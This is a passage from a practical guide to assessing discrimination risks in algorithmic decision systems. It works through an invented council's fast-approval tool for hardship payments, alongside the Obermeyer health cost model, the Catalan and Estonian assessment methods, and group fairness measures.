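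US health systems used this commercial model to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. Doctors received information about everyone above the 55th percentile and decided whether each patient would benefit. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

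The model predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A team that tested only how well the model predicted costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

In the health records, however, Black patients at the score for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. This was because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

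To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure shows the size of the health gap, but it came from the simulation rather than a working model.

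They then trained three new models on the hospital's data with the same method, changing only the target. The table shows which patients each model placed in its top 3%, and their share of all costs and active chronic conditions.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
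| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model identified. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, which is a worthwhile trade-off if the programme exists to help ill people. Even this target may understate need among people who seldom see a doctor, because a condition counts only after someone diagnoses it.

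Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a share of 18.3%, and choosing the sickest of them would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

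Predicting cost was an understandable choice because insurers hold good data on costs, the programmes were partly meant to save money, and much of the industry did the same. The mistake is easier to spot when a team writes the goal, "find the patients with the greatest health needs", next to the target, "total cost next year". Someone can then ask which patients cost less than expected given their illnesses. The Estonian instructions have no separate box for the target variable, so teams should add one.

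The council needs that box too. Instead of its supplier's target, it could use the final decision, made after any evidence has arrived. This would also count people whom caseworkers first questioned and then approved, but it would still leave out anyone they wrongly refused. Amsterdam had to deal with a related problem in the training labels for its welfare screening tool. The council could ask the supplier to train one version on each target and compare the people each version picks, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

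### People whom the records leave out

A badly chosen database field can exclude people even when no model is involved. England's cervical screening programme is a real counterpart to the cervical-screening model that misses some transgender men. The programme invites everyone registered as female unless their medical record shows that they have no cervix (Public Health England, 2020), so it uses registered sex as a proxy for having a cervix.

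Some patients adapt to the database. Public Health England (2019) described a man who had kept the title "Ms" on his records, partly because he feared losing his screening reminders. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that, in a survey of 140 trans men and non-binary people, those with a male marker on their records were less likely to book an appointment.

Patients outside the routine cervical screening system can ask a GP or clinic to opt them in, according to the current guidance, *Cervical screening for trans and non binary people* (updated August 2026). This helps people who know about the gap, but they have to correct it themselves. Some health software in New Zealand has had the same fault. Moira Clunie of the rainbow organisation Te Ngākau Kahukura, quoted by RNZ (2022), argued that doctors could not rely on recorded sex or gender to predict what a patient needs.

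A model trained on past invitations would repeat the error, and a test on the same records would not reveal it. A better field would record whether the patient has a cervix. The English programme already uses that information to remove people from the list, and could in principle use it to add them.

A team should write down what each important field represents and for whom its value is wrong or missing. For example, the council's form has a field for employer, which an applicant with three casual jobs may leave empty.

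### Recording the baseline

The team should measure the existing process before the new system changes it. Finlex's *How to assess?*, part of Finland's official equality guidance, recommends reviewing an organisation's main functions from the viewpoint of different groups of users. For the council, that means measuring last year's waiting times, requests for evidence and decisions separately for each group.

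Suppose the council received 10,000 applications last year, 8,000 from native speakers of the country's main language and 2,000 from non-native speakers. Native speakers waited 20 days on average, and non-native speakers waited 30. Caseworkers requested further evidence from 2,400 native speakers (30%) and 900 non-native speakers (45%). These figures give reason to doubt the supplier's target, because a tool that learns from applications without such requests will probably favour native speakers.

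They also give the council something to compare the tool with. Suppose it picks 15% of native speakers' applications and 5% of the others', the council pays those in two days, and waits for everyone else stay the same:

- Native speakers: 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 20 = 17.3 days
- Other applicants: 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 30 = 28.6 days

The average wait falls for both groups, but the gap between them grows from 10 to 11.3 days. A council that looked only at the overall average would call this a success. Without a baseline, it could not tell how much of the gap came from the tool.

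The old process is useful for comparison, but it may not be an acceptable standard. If caseworkers ask non-native speakers for unnecessary evidence, a tool that is "no worse than before" will preserve the problem. The council should find out why the two groups' figures differ before it decides how large a gap it can accept.

### Listing the affected groups

The list should start with the characteristics that the country's law protects, then add other groups that matter for the particular process. First language is not among the nine protected characteristics in the British Equality Act, but a gap between language groups could well point to indirect discrimination, as with the job advertisement for native speakers.

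The team should then look at combinations of characteristics. Researchers at Demos Helsinki found that intersectional discrimination, which affects people through two or more characteristics together, is a key concern across sectors. A disabled applicant who is still learning the main language may need help with both the form and a request for medical evidence. Figures for all disabled people, most of whom are native speakers, could hide that difficulty.

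Some combinations will include too few people for a reliable statistic. In a group of 20 people, a single decision changes the selection rate by five percentage points, which is the whole margin in the council's draft equality goal. For small groups, the team can read individual files and talk to applicants or the organisations that advise them. The team should keep these groups on the list even if it cannot calculate a useful rate for them.

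The council needs another source of information about people who never apply. Non-native speakers make up 20% of its applicants. If census data showed that they make up 30% of low-income households in the area, many of them would probably be missing out on payments. Advice centres and interpreters might know why. The tool did not cause this problem, but it could make the effects worse, because only people who manage to apply would be paid faster.

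### A short passport for the council's tool

The invented council could complete its first version as follows. The last four rows are additions to the Estonian template.

| Entry | First version |
|---|---|
| System and version | Hardship fast-approval tool, prototype 1 |
| Owner and provider | Head of benefits; outside supplier |
| Direct goal | Pick out applications from people who are clearly entitled |
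| Indirect goal | Get money to people in hardship sooner |
| Affected people | Applicants and their households, caseworkers, past applicants whose files train the tool, eligible people who do not apply |
| Trigger | A resident submits an application |
| Input | Online form and income records |
| Purpose of processing | Estimate whether the applicant is clearly entitled |
| Output | "Fast approval" or "ordinary queue" |
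| Use of the output | The council pays fast-approval cases within two days; caseworkers read the rest |
| Model and hosting | Blank; the supplier must answer before the contract |
| Alternatives | More caseworkers, a shorter form, or a rule based on existing benefits |
| Target variable | Past approval without a request for evidence; the council wants to compare it with the final decision |
| Baseline | 8,000 native speakers waited 20 days on average; 2,000 others waited 30 |
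| Gaps in the data | People wrongly refused, people who gave up, people who never applied |

The blank entry needs the name of the person who will fill it in and a deadline. The council can get answers about the model most easily before it signs the contract, because the supplier could still lose the sale.

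## Finding and rating the ways it could discriminate

Once the team has described the system, it can look for ways the system might discriminate. It can review the project stage by stage, imagine scenarios, consult the people affected, or ask a language model for suggestions. These methods tend to reveal different problems. In the invented council, an analyst who studies the training data may discover that the tool will pass over non-native speakers. The analyst probably won't think of an applicant whose violent ex-partner can still see their joint bank account, but a worker at a women's refuge would.

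### Reviewing the project stage by stage

The Alan Turing Institute's workbook for civil servants treats bias as something that can enter at any point in a project. Leslie and colleagues set out a three-step self-assessment that the team repeats at each stage. The team first identifies which aspects of fairness are at stake, such as the data, the model's design or the way staff use the results. It then examines how its own project could go wrong in those respects, and finally decides how to correct or prevent each problem. The workbook includes a 25-page taxonomy of biases, arranged by project stage, to prompt the team.

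The table shows what a first review of the council's tool might produce.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | The target counts only approvals without a request for evidence, which are rarer among non-native speakers | Train a second version on the final decision and compare |
| Preparing the data | The tool treats an empty "employer" field as a warning sign, but the applicant may have three casual jobs | Let applicants enter several employers |
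| Choosing and training the model | The supplier picks the model with the best overall accuracy, which may do badly for a small group | Ask for each candidate's results by group |
| Testing | Last year's files leave out people who gave up on the form | Collect evidence from advice centres |
| Use by staff | Caseworkers assume that an application left in the ordinary queue must be doubtful | Monitor requests for evidence by group |

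The taxonomy covers several biases in how staff use a system. Over-reliant staff stop looking for errors that the system has missed. Over-compliant staff follow its output even when other evidence contradicts it. Staff who distrust the system ignore it when it is right, perhaps more often for some groups than for others. A team that lists "a human checks the result" as a safeguard should therefore consider which of these habits its staff are likely to develop.

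The review is good at finding causes because it follows the team's own decisions. It is weaker at finding consequences, since an entry about an empty data field doesn't show what three more weeks without money would do to a family. The review also depends on what its participants already know.

*ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm with the help of participants, tries to connect types of bias to their consequences. It uses 40 short stories written by ChatGPT, one for each combination of two fields of use, five types of bias and four roles. Each story addresses the reader as "you" and ends with a question, and participants choose the harms they see from a list. Those who read as a patient or an applicant also consider harms to their social group. The list makes answers easy to compare, but participants can't use it to report harms that nobody had anticipated. *ECHO* also leaves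 out harms to society as a whole, because these are hard to trace to particular decisions about an AI system.

### Imagining scenarios

A scenario starts with a person and follows what happens to them. Designers have used fiction this way for some time. In the Black Mirror Writers Room, for example, participants invent stories about emerging technology in the style of the television series. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds each story from seven elements: what the AI does, who uses it, whom they use it on, the context, the expected benefit, the possible harm, and how things go wrong.

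A workshop at the council could fill in the seven elements like this:

- *Capability:* the tool picks out applications for fast approval.
- *User:* the council's benefits team.
- *Subject:* a woman who has just left a violent partner.
- *Context:* she applies from a friend's flat and writes in the comments box that he must not find out.
- *Benefit:* she gets money in two days.
- *Failure:* nobody reads the comment, and the council pays into an account that she still shares with him.
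- *Harm:* he sees the council's name on the payment and works out where she is.

Under the old process, a caseworker would have read the comment. The tool would remove this safeguard, which the council had never written down, and reviewers examining only the data and models could easily miss its loss.

The team can then shorten each story to a line that it can rate. Bogdanov and colleagues recommend stating an event, or a short chain of events, and the specific kind of harm it causes. The council might write, "The tool approves an application without anyone reading the comments, and the payment reveals the applicant's whereabouts to a violent ex-partner." The Estonian method separates collecting threats from judging their importance, so that nobody dismisses an idea too early. The team then drops threats below a threshold it has set in advance and groups similar ones. Bogdanov and colleagues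 suggest describing 10 to 30 threats per system.

Some experimental evidence suggests that stories help people think more widely. Zhao and colleagues asked 45 participants to describe the possible benefits and harms of AI health products. One group worked without help, a second read stories first, and a third discussed the stories with experts simulated by a language model. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without stories, 79.1% of answers fell into three types: poorer health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, political and civic harms, or violence that technology makes easier.

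The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. H is higher when answers are more evenly spread, and for 17 types it cannot exceed 4.09. 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.329 | 5.0 |
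| Read stories | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Discussed stories | 3.701 | 13.0 |

The differences are large, but listing a wider range of harms isn't necessarily more accurate. If a health app's main danger is a loss of privacy, a group that mentions all 17 types equally often has set its priorities badly. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and the study measured only what they wrote at the time.

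Workshops also tend to produce vivid stories about individuals, so they can miss a small, steady gap between two large groups, even though it may harm far more people. The council is more likely to find that kind of gap in its baseline figures.

### Consulting the people affected

The people a system will affect can correct the team's guesses about what would harm them. The law largely leaves the organisation to decide whether to consult them. The European Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act would have required most deployers to involve representatives of affected groups and give them six weeks to respond. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, explains that the final text dropped this duty.

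Assessors can easily leave out the people affected. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, developed a model for fundamental rights impact assessments with public bodies and companies, which tried it on real systems. *Model FRIA* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) includes questions about which communities the system might affect and who else should take part, such as civil society groups, independent experts or journalists. But each trial case went through four rounds of work, all carried out by experts: an analysis by the organisation's own specialists, a discussion with an expert on rights assessments, a meeting of experts from all the participating organisations, and a final review by the specialists. Mantelero and colleagues describe the assessment as expert work that a layperson cannot carry out.

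That is probably right about the legal analysis, but a layperson may still know more about the harm. An official might regard a three-week delay as an inconvenience, while someone who has waited three weeks for a hardship payment can explain that she borrowed at high interest or lost her room. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls it dangerous to reduce the assessment to a checklist. Outsiders make that harder to do because they raise issues the form doesn't cover.

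#### Whom to ask, and when

The council should speak to people who received a payment, people it refused, and people who gave up. Those who gave up are the hardest to reach, but advice centres, food banks and interpreters can help find them. The council should also speak to caseworkers, who know which applications look simple but aren't. Organisations that represent disabled people or migrants can describe problems across many cases, but the council also needs to hear from disabled people and migrants themselves.

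The first conversation should happen before the council signs the contract, because some people may say that the council should shorten the form instead of buying a tool. A second is useful once a prototype exists. The council could show participants a dozen made-up applications, point out which ones the tool picked, and ask what happens next to the people left in the queue, which participants can answer without technical knowledge.

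#### Paying people

The council should pay applicants for their time, as it pays its consultants. The fee should cover preparation as well as the meeting, and the council should pay separately for travel, childcare and interpreters. It is better to pay on the day, because many participants can't wait a month for reimbursement. The council should also check in advance whether the fee counts as income, because it could reduce a participant's benefits. It should make clear that neither taking part nor criticising the tool will affect anyone's application.

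#### Recording advice that the council rejects

An organisation doesn't have to follow all the advice it gets. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with a pilot of its welfare screening tool after a panel that included benefit recipients had objected. But if the record contains only the advice that an organisation accepted, readers can't tell whether the consultation had any influence. An entry in the invented council's log might read:

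Four of nine applicants and the advice centre advised against buying the tool. They proposed a rule instead, under which everyone who already receives a means-tested benefit would be paid within two days. The head of benefits rejected this advice for now because the rule would miss people who have just lost their jobs and have not yet claimed a benefit. The decision would change if the tool reached no more of these people than the rule does. The reply went to participants on 14 May.

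The fourth line makes the reason testable. The council has to reopen the question if it later finds that the tool also misses people who have just lost their jobs.

Consultation will miss some forms of discrimination. An applicant knows how long she waited but not how long others did, so she can't tell that her language group waits ten days longer on average. People in the worst circumstances are also the least likely to come to a meeting.

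### Asking a language model

A language model can list many possible harms in seconds. In 2023 Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented AHA!, a method that pairs the people a system might affect with common ways AI goes wrong, and turns each pair into a short unfinished story. Crowd workers and a language model then completed the stories with harms that might follow, producing 4,113 descriptions for five imagined systems. Together they gave a more varied set of harms than either did alone, which is a reason not to rely only on the model.

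*Farsight* (2024) added similar help to the software people use to write prompts for AI applications. It shows news of AI incidents similar to the user's prompt and generates a branching diagram of possible uses, the people involved and the harms to them, which users can edit and add to. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it, and found it more useful than existing resources. This improvement matters more than the number of suggestions, because a team also has to recognise problems the software doesn't suggest.

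The suggestions also have gaps. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compared descriptions of harms generated by several language models with the harms in a large collection of news coverage. Models that only followed instructions neglected some categories that appeared in the news. A small model further trained on the news examples generated descriptions about as good as GPT-4's. News coverage is an imperfect standard, though, since journalists report fears as well as events and may overlook harms to people with little public voice.

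#### Learning from past incidents

A newer approach starts from harms that have happened elsewhere. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, collected 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products. Their system compares a new product with the incidents on eight features, including technology, field of use and intended users, and on the wording of the descriptions. It suggests the five most relevant incidents, and a language model describes how something similar could happen with the new product. For a digital wallet, the system suggested a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. For the same wallet, a plain text search suggested a dispute about the training data of an image generator.

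GPT-4o, the language model that judged the results, rated the system's suggestions above the text search's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings that the researchers used to train the system, so it may have favored the system partly because the system was trained on its ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which reduces this concern somewhat.

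The feature-based system also made a mistake that would matter to a welfare agency. For a business product that helps companies decide when to intervene, it suggested a complaint about chatbot data, while the text search found a case in which an insurer had used AI to deny patients further care. The insurance case was more relevant because the product and the insurer's AI both influence important decisions, even though their industries have little in common.

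Tang and colleagues then asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to draw up a risk assessment plan, use the system, and revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, so another hour of thinking might have produced part of the improvement. The participants also pointed out gaps in the system. Its original eight features included a product's intended users but not the vulnerable groups the product might harm. The researchers added vulnerable groups and twelve other features, among them existing safeguards and the laws that apply.

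#### Do the predicted harms happen?

None of these studies tracked a system after deployment to see which predicted harms occurred. Tang and colleagues did test their system on 150 products that appeared after its training data ended, and GPT-4o preferred its suggestions for 85.3% of them. This shows that the system can still find relevant incidents for newer products, but not that those products later caused similar harm.

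Researchers could run a better test by giving assessors only the pre-launch documents for systems whose effects are now known, such as the American hospital model that predicted costs. Researchers could then count how many real harms each method found and how many false alarms it raised. Language models would be difficult to test this way because many were trained on text about the famous cases. Today's models would probably make better suggestions than GPT-4o, but a team would still not know which suggestions to believe.

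For now, the council can use a language model to extend its list but not to confirm that the list is complete. The team should write its own list first, because people who start from a model's fluent list may stop thinking. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about automated tools in general. Someone should then check each of the model's suggestions against the description of the system and delete those that could apply to any AI product. A suggestion such as "The tool may be biased against minorities" isn't useful until someone can name the group, the cause and the harm.

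### Rating each harm

The council may now have 20 or 30 possible harms and can't deal with all of them at once. Rating them helps it decide which ones require a change to the design. In May 2026 the European Commission's research department published advice on this for scientists who apply for EU money, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). It was written to match the AI Act, but it is not official EU guidance and creates no new duties. The method rates each right separately on four levels and gives no numerical score (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

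Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, also led the group that developed the Catalan model. Both methods use four ratings: the probability of the harm, the share of people exposed to it, its gravity, and the effort needed to reverse it. Mantelero and colleagues define the Catalan levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely | Few of the people concerned | Minor | Some lost time or irritation |
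| Medium | Could happen | Some of them | Significant | Extra costs, fear or stress |
| High | Probable | Most of them | Serious | Financial loss or worse health |
| Very high | Highly probable | Nearly all of them | Serious, perhaps irreversible | Impossible, as with lasting illness or death |

The assessor combines probability and exposure into a likelihood rating, and gravity and effort into a severity rating. A coloured grid then combines the two ratings into an overall risk level for that right, with no level for "no risk". The assessor chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates what remains.

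Mantelero told APDCAT that the group chose four levels because people given three or five tend to put everything in the middle. With four, an unsure assessor has to lean one way, which makes the judgement easier to challenge but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

#### Why not take an average?

A single score for the whole system can hide the most serious problem. Suppose the council converted the levels into numbers from 1 to 4 and rated its tool 4 for non-discrimination and 1 for each of three other rights. The average would be 1.75, which rounds to "medium". If the team then added four more rights that the tool hardly affects, also rated 1, the average would fall to 1.375, which rounds to "low", even though the risk of discrimination had not changed.

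The legal reason for rating each right separately is that good treatment in one respect doesn't compensate someone for a violation in another. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of a system that has little effect on data protection but a large effect on freedom of expression. The two ratings can't be averaged into a medium effect on rights. An organisation may still have to weigh competing interests, but it should do so only after rating each right, so that readers can see what it gave up. In one of the Catalan cases, a university accepted some loss of student privacy because its analytics platform supported the right to education.

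Averaging across people causes the same problem. If 30 of the council's 10,000 applicants have fled a violent partner and face a very high risk (scored 4), and everyone else faces a low risk (scored 1), the average is (30 × 4 + 9,970 × 1) / 10,000 = 1.009. A council relying on that average would do nothing for those 30 people.

Rating each right separately does not fully solve this, because exposure depends on whom the assessor counts. Among all applicants, 30 people are "few", so exposure is low, which lowers the likelihood rating. But if the assessor counts only applicants who have fled a partner and still share a bank account, nearly everyone is exposed. The Catalan definition refers to the people who might be exposed to the system, not the whole population, but it leaves the assessor to decide who those people are. The council should give each affected group its own line and measure exposure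 within that group.

#### The Catalan model in practice

Mantelero and colleagues report that experienced people can finish a first round of assessment in two or three meetings of three hours each. Their published cases cover student assessment, human resources, cancer imaging and a voice assistant for older people. They present these as examples of how organisations used the method rather than as model answers. They left out some cases in which the assessment had changed the design, because those cases were confidential, so outsiders can't check what may be the best evidence for the method.

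The written fundamental rights assessment is fairly short. In DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that also includes a data protection assessment, it takes up only the last five pages.

In October 2026 the Catalan authority turned the model into free software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) explains that users describe the system, select the rights it may affect, give four ratings for each right, add measures and rate the remaining risk. The program runs on the user's computer and exports a report. It makes assessments easier to complete and compare, but the authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If a council doesn't know about the joint-account problem, its report will omit it.

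### How Estonia's method differs

People using the Catalan model rate the effect on each right, while those using the Estonian method rate each threat. Rating threats suits developers because a threat such as "the tool treats an empty employer field as a warning sign" describes something they can fix, whereas a right such as non-discrimination may be at risk from ten different faults. But a team rating each threat separately can miss the combined effect of ten minor threats that all fall on the same group. A team could use both methods by giving each threat its own line and adding a column for the right it affects.

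Before rating a threat, the Estonian working group writes down what would have to happen for it to occur, whether something similar has happened elsewhere, which laws it might break and what protection already exists. Each member then scores the threat's impact and likelihood. Bogdanov and colleagues advise members to score privately at first, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence the rest, and to explain their scores in a sentence or two.

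The group then agrees on a final score. It can use the mean if the scale has equal steps, and the most common score otherwise. This is different from averaging across rights, because the members are all judging the same threat, but it can also hide the view of the member who knows most. Suppose four people give the joint-account threat an impact of 2 out of 5, and a former refuge worker gives it 5. The mean is 2.6 and the most common score is 2, so the person who knows most has hardly changed the result. The Estonian workbook draws a graph of the scores, and the group should use it to find such disagreements and hear the reasons for them before settling on a number.

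#### Deciding what to do about a threat

For each threat that scores above a chosen threshold, the group looks for remedies. It can change or replace the model, adjust its settings, or change how people use the results. It then scores the threat again as if the remedy were in place. The new score is still a guess, and a team under pressure to launch will be tempted to set it too low.

A remedy can also discriminate. Bogdanov and colleagues mention barring at-risk groups from using the system as one organisational measure. If the council excluded disabled applicants from fast approval because the tool works poorly for them, they would all wait longer than other applicants. Excluding people is defensible only if they get something at least as good, such as a caseworker who reads their applications the same day.

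Finally, the group marks each remaining risk as acceptable or unacceptable and gives its reasons. Someone with authority to accept risks for the organisation then decides whether to deploy the system, deploy it with changes, or drop it. The record separates changes that must happen from those that can wait. The same person confirms that there is money or staff for the compulsory changes, because promised work such as retraining the model may not happen otherwise.

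### Three lines from the council's register

The invented council could record its most important threats like this. It uses the four Catalan ratings and measures exposure within each group.

| Cause | Group | Harm | Rating | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool learns from approvals without a request for evidence, and caseworkers question non-native speakers more often | Entitled non-native speakers | They wait weeks while others get money in two days, and some borrow or fall behind with rent | Probability high; exposure high; gravity high; effort high | Supplier trains a version on the final decision; council compares whom each version picks before signing | Head of benefits |
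| Caseworkers treat the ordinary queue as a sign of a doubtful claim | Disabled applicants with several sources of income | More requests for evidence and more wrongful refusals | Probability medium; exposure medium; gravity high; effort medium | Tell staff that the queue is no reason for suspicion; check requests for evidence by group every month | Caseworker team manager |
| The council pays without anyone reading the comments or checking for a shared account | Applicants who have left a violent partner | The payment reveals where they are, and the partner may attack them | Probability medium; exposure very high; gravity very high; effort very high | A caseworker reads every application with a comment or shared account on the day it arrives, and phones if it is safe | Safeguarding lead |

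The evidence behind the ratings varies. The first line is based on the council's baseline figures for requests for evidence. The second is a guess about how staff will behave, which the council can check in a trial. The third came from a refuge worker and may affect only a few dozen people a year. Most of them are probably women, so the harm could also amount to indirect sex discrimination.

The council needs to fix the joint-account threat before launch, even if it affects few people. It can make the caseworker's check a condition of launch and test that check with made-up applications. The threat to non-native speakers is harder to resolve, because some gap between the groups may remain even with a better target variable. The council still has to decide how large a gap it would accept.

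## Writing equality goals that can be checked

The council's register records a risk that non-native speakers who are entitled to money will wait weeks for it while others get theirs in two days. A goal would commit the council in a way that recording the risk doesn't, provided that someone outside the project could tell from the test results whether the council had met it.

### From a value to a commitment

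A team turns a value into a goal by making it more specific. The invented council starts with "equality" and decides that two applicants who are both entitled to a payment should have the same chance of getting it quickly, whatever their first language. It can then measure the share of entitled applicants in each language group whom the tool picks. It still has to choose how large a difference between groups to allow and set out what it will do if the tool exceeds that limit.

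A usable goal has eight parts.

| Part | The council's entry | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Non-native speakers | A good average hides a bad result for a few |
| Outcome | Fast approval, with payment in two days | The team counts something easier, such as forms processed |
| Measure | Share of entitled applicants whom the tool picks | After the test, the team reports whichever figure looks best |
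| Limit | At most 5 percentage points lower | The team can call any gap small |
| Comparison | Native speakers | Nobody can tell whether 75% is good or bad |
| Evidence | Last year's decided applications, with a second look at some refusals | The supplier tests on data that suit its product |
| Owner | Head of benefits | Nobody in particular has to act |
| If the tool misses it | The council does not launch | People note the result and carry on |

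The council's early draft about disabled applicants had seven of these parts but no owner, so no particular person was responsible for stopping the launch.

### The fairness position statement

David Leslie proposed this public, plain-language statement in the Alan Turing Institute's 2019 guidance for the British government. He tells teams to write it after they have built their chosen definition of fairness into the system. The online ethics guide *Principle of Discriminatory non-harm for fairness, key considerations for outcome fairness* quotes this passage.

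The 2023 workbook by Leslie and colleagues adds a short template for the project's name, the date, the team members, the fairness measures and the reasons for choosing them. In this version, the team writes the statement as soon as it has settled on its measures. This is an improvement because a team that waits until the system is built may already know which measures the system does well on.

The template has no space for a limit, an owner, the evidence or the consequence of failure. A team could enter "equal true positive rates", give a sensible reason, and launch a tool with a gap of 20 percentage points without contradicting its statement. The council should add the missing parts, and it should publish the statement before the test so that an advice centre can object to the measure while the council can still change it.

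### Microsoft's fairness goals

Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI, required product teams to set limits (Microsoft, 2022). The standard's three fairness goals match the three kinds of harm researchers usually distinguish.

| Goal | Systems it covers | What the team sets before testing |
|---|---|---|
| F1, quality of service | Those that might work less well for some groups | Any minimum performance for all groups, and a maximum difference between groups |
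| F2, allocation | Those that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in areas such as jobs, housing, health care and social welfare | A maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive them |
| F3, representation | Those that describe or depict people, cultures or society | A plan for finding stereotyping, demeaning or erasing output, with no numerical limit |

According to *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022), Microsoft's standard follows the steps the company took to improve its speech-to-text software, which had worked less well for some groups. One lesson was to involve experts early, because they could help explain why performance varied. For each goal, teams using Microsoft's impact assessment template identify the affected groups, rank them by priority, and explain how the goal applies to them. Some of these groups should be defined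 by a combination of characteristics.

A team that misses one of the fairness limits in Microsoft's "Responsible Release Criteria" can still release its product, but it must first reconsider the data and design, record any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, and tell customers about the gap. For speech recognition, one of Microsoft's examples of such a factor is background noise. Noise can explain a gap without excusing it, because if people in one group more often work in noisy places, the software still works worse for them.

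Microsoft has since replaced this version. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a redesigned standard with separate chapters for the AI the company develops and the AI it deploys. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and others only to particular cases such as AI agents. The 2022 goals are still a useful example of how to write limits, but not a guide to what Microsoft's teams must do today.

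### Counting right and wrong picks

Most measures of fairness between groups use the four counts in a confusion matrix, which compares what a system did with what it should have done.

Suppose the council ran a version of its tool on last year's 10,000 applications. Group A is the 8,000 native speakers, of whom 40% were entitled to a payment. Group B is the 2,000 non-native speakers, of whom 20% were entitled. In both groups the tool finds 80% of the entitled people and wrongly picks 10% of the rest.

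| | Picked | Not picked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, entitled | 2,560 true positives | 640 false negatives | 3,200 |
| Group A, not entitled | 480 false positives | 4,320 true negatives | 4,800 |
| Group B, entitled | 320 true positives | 80 false negatives | 400 |
| Group B, not entitled | 160 false positives | 1,440 true negatives | 1,600 |

The next table uses TP, FP, TN and FN for these four counts.

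| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 38% | 24% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 84% | 67% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 16% | 33% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone in the group | 6% | 8% |

Researchers call equal selection rates "demographic parity" or "statistical parity". They call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity", and equal true and false positive rates "equalised odds". The council's tool has equalised odds, yet it picks a much smaller share of group B, and its picks from that group are wrong twice as often.

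### The harm behind each measure

The right measure depends on what happens to the people the system selects. The council's tool gives them a benefit, so the main harm falls on entitled people it misses. The true positive rate tracks that harm because each missed person lowers the rate.

The other measures track different problems. A gap in selection rates shows that one group gets less of the benefit, whatever the reason. A higher false positive rate means more people who aren't entitled receive money, which costs the council and also costs them if it later demands repayment. Low precision in one group could lead staff to distrust the tool's picks from that group and start checking them again, which would delay payments to entitled people.

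The priorities change when being picked is a burden, as it was for the students whom DUO investigated. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are investigated. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare screening tool, is the share of everyone in a group who is wrongly investigated. The false discovery rate is the share of investigations that were unjustified. If it is higher for one group, investigators are acting on weaker evidence against that group.

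*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) formally sets out the assumptions behind such choices. Equalised odds is the right measure if people with the same true status have the same claim to fair treatment, if a decision is worth the same to them in either group, and if the decision matters both to people who qualify and to people who don't. If only those who qualify have a claim, equal true positive rates are enough. The council's case is close to that, but it is doubtful that a decision is worth the same in both groups. A disabled applicant who has to pay for care or special transport may lose more by waiting three weeks than other applicants would. The council may therefore want a stricter limit for disabled applicants.

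### Fairness between individuals

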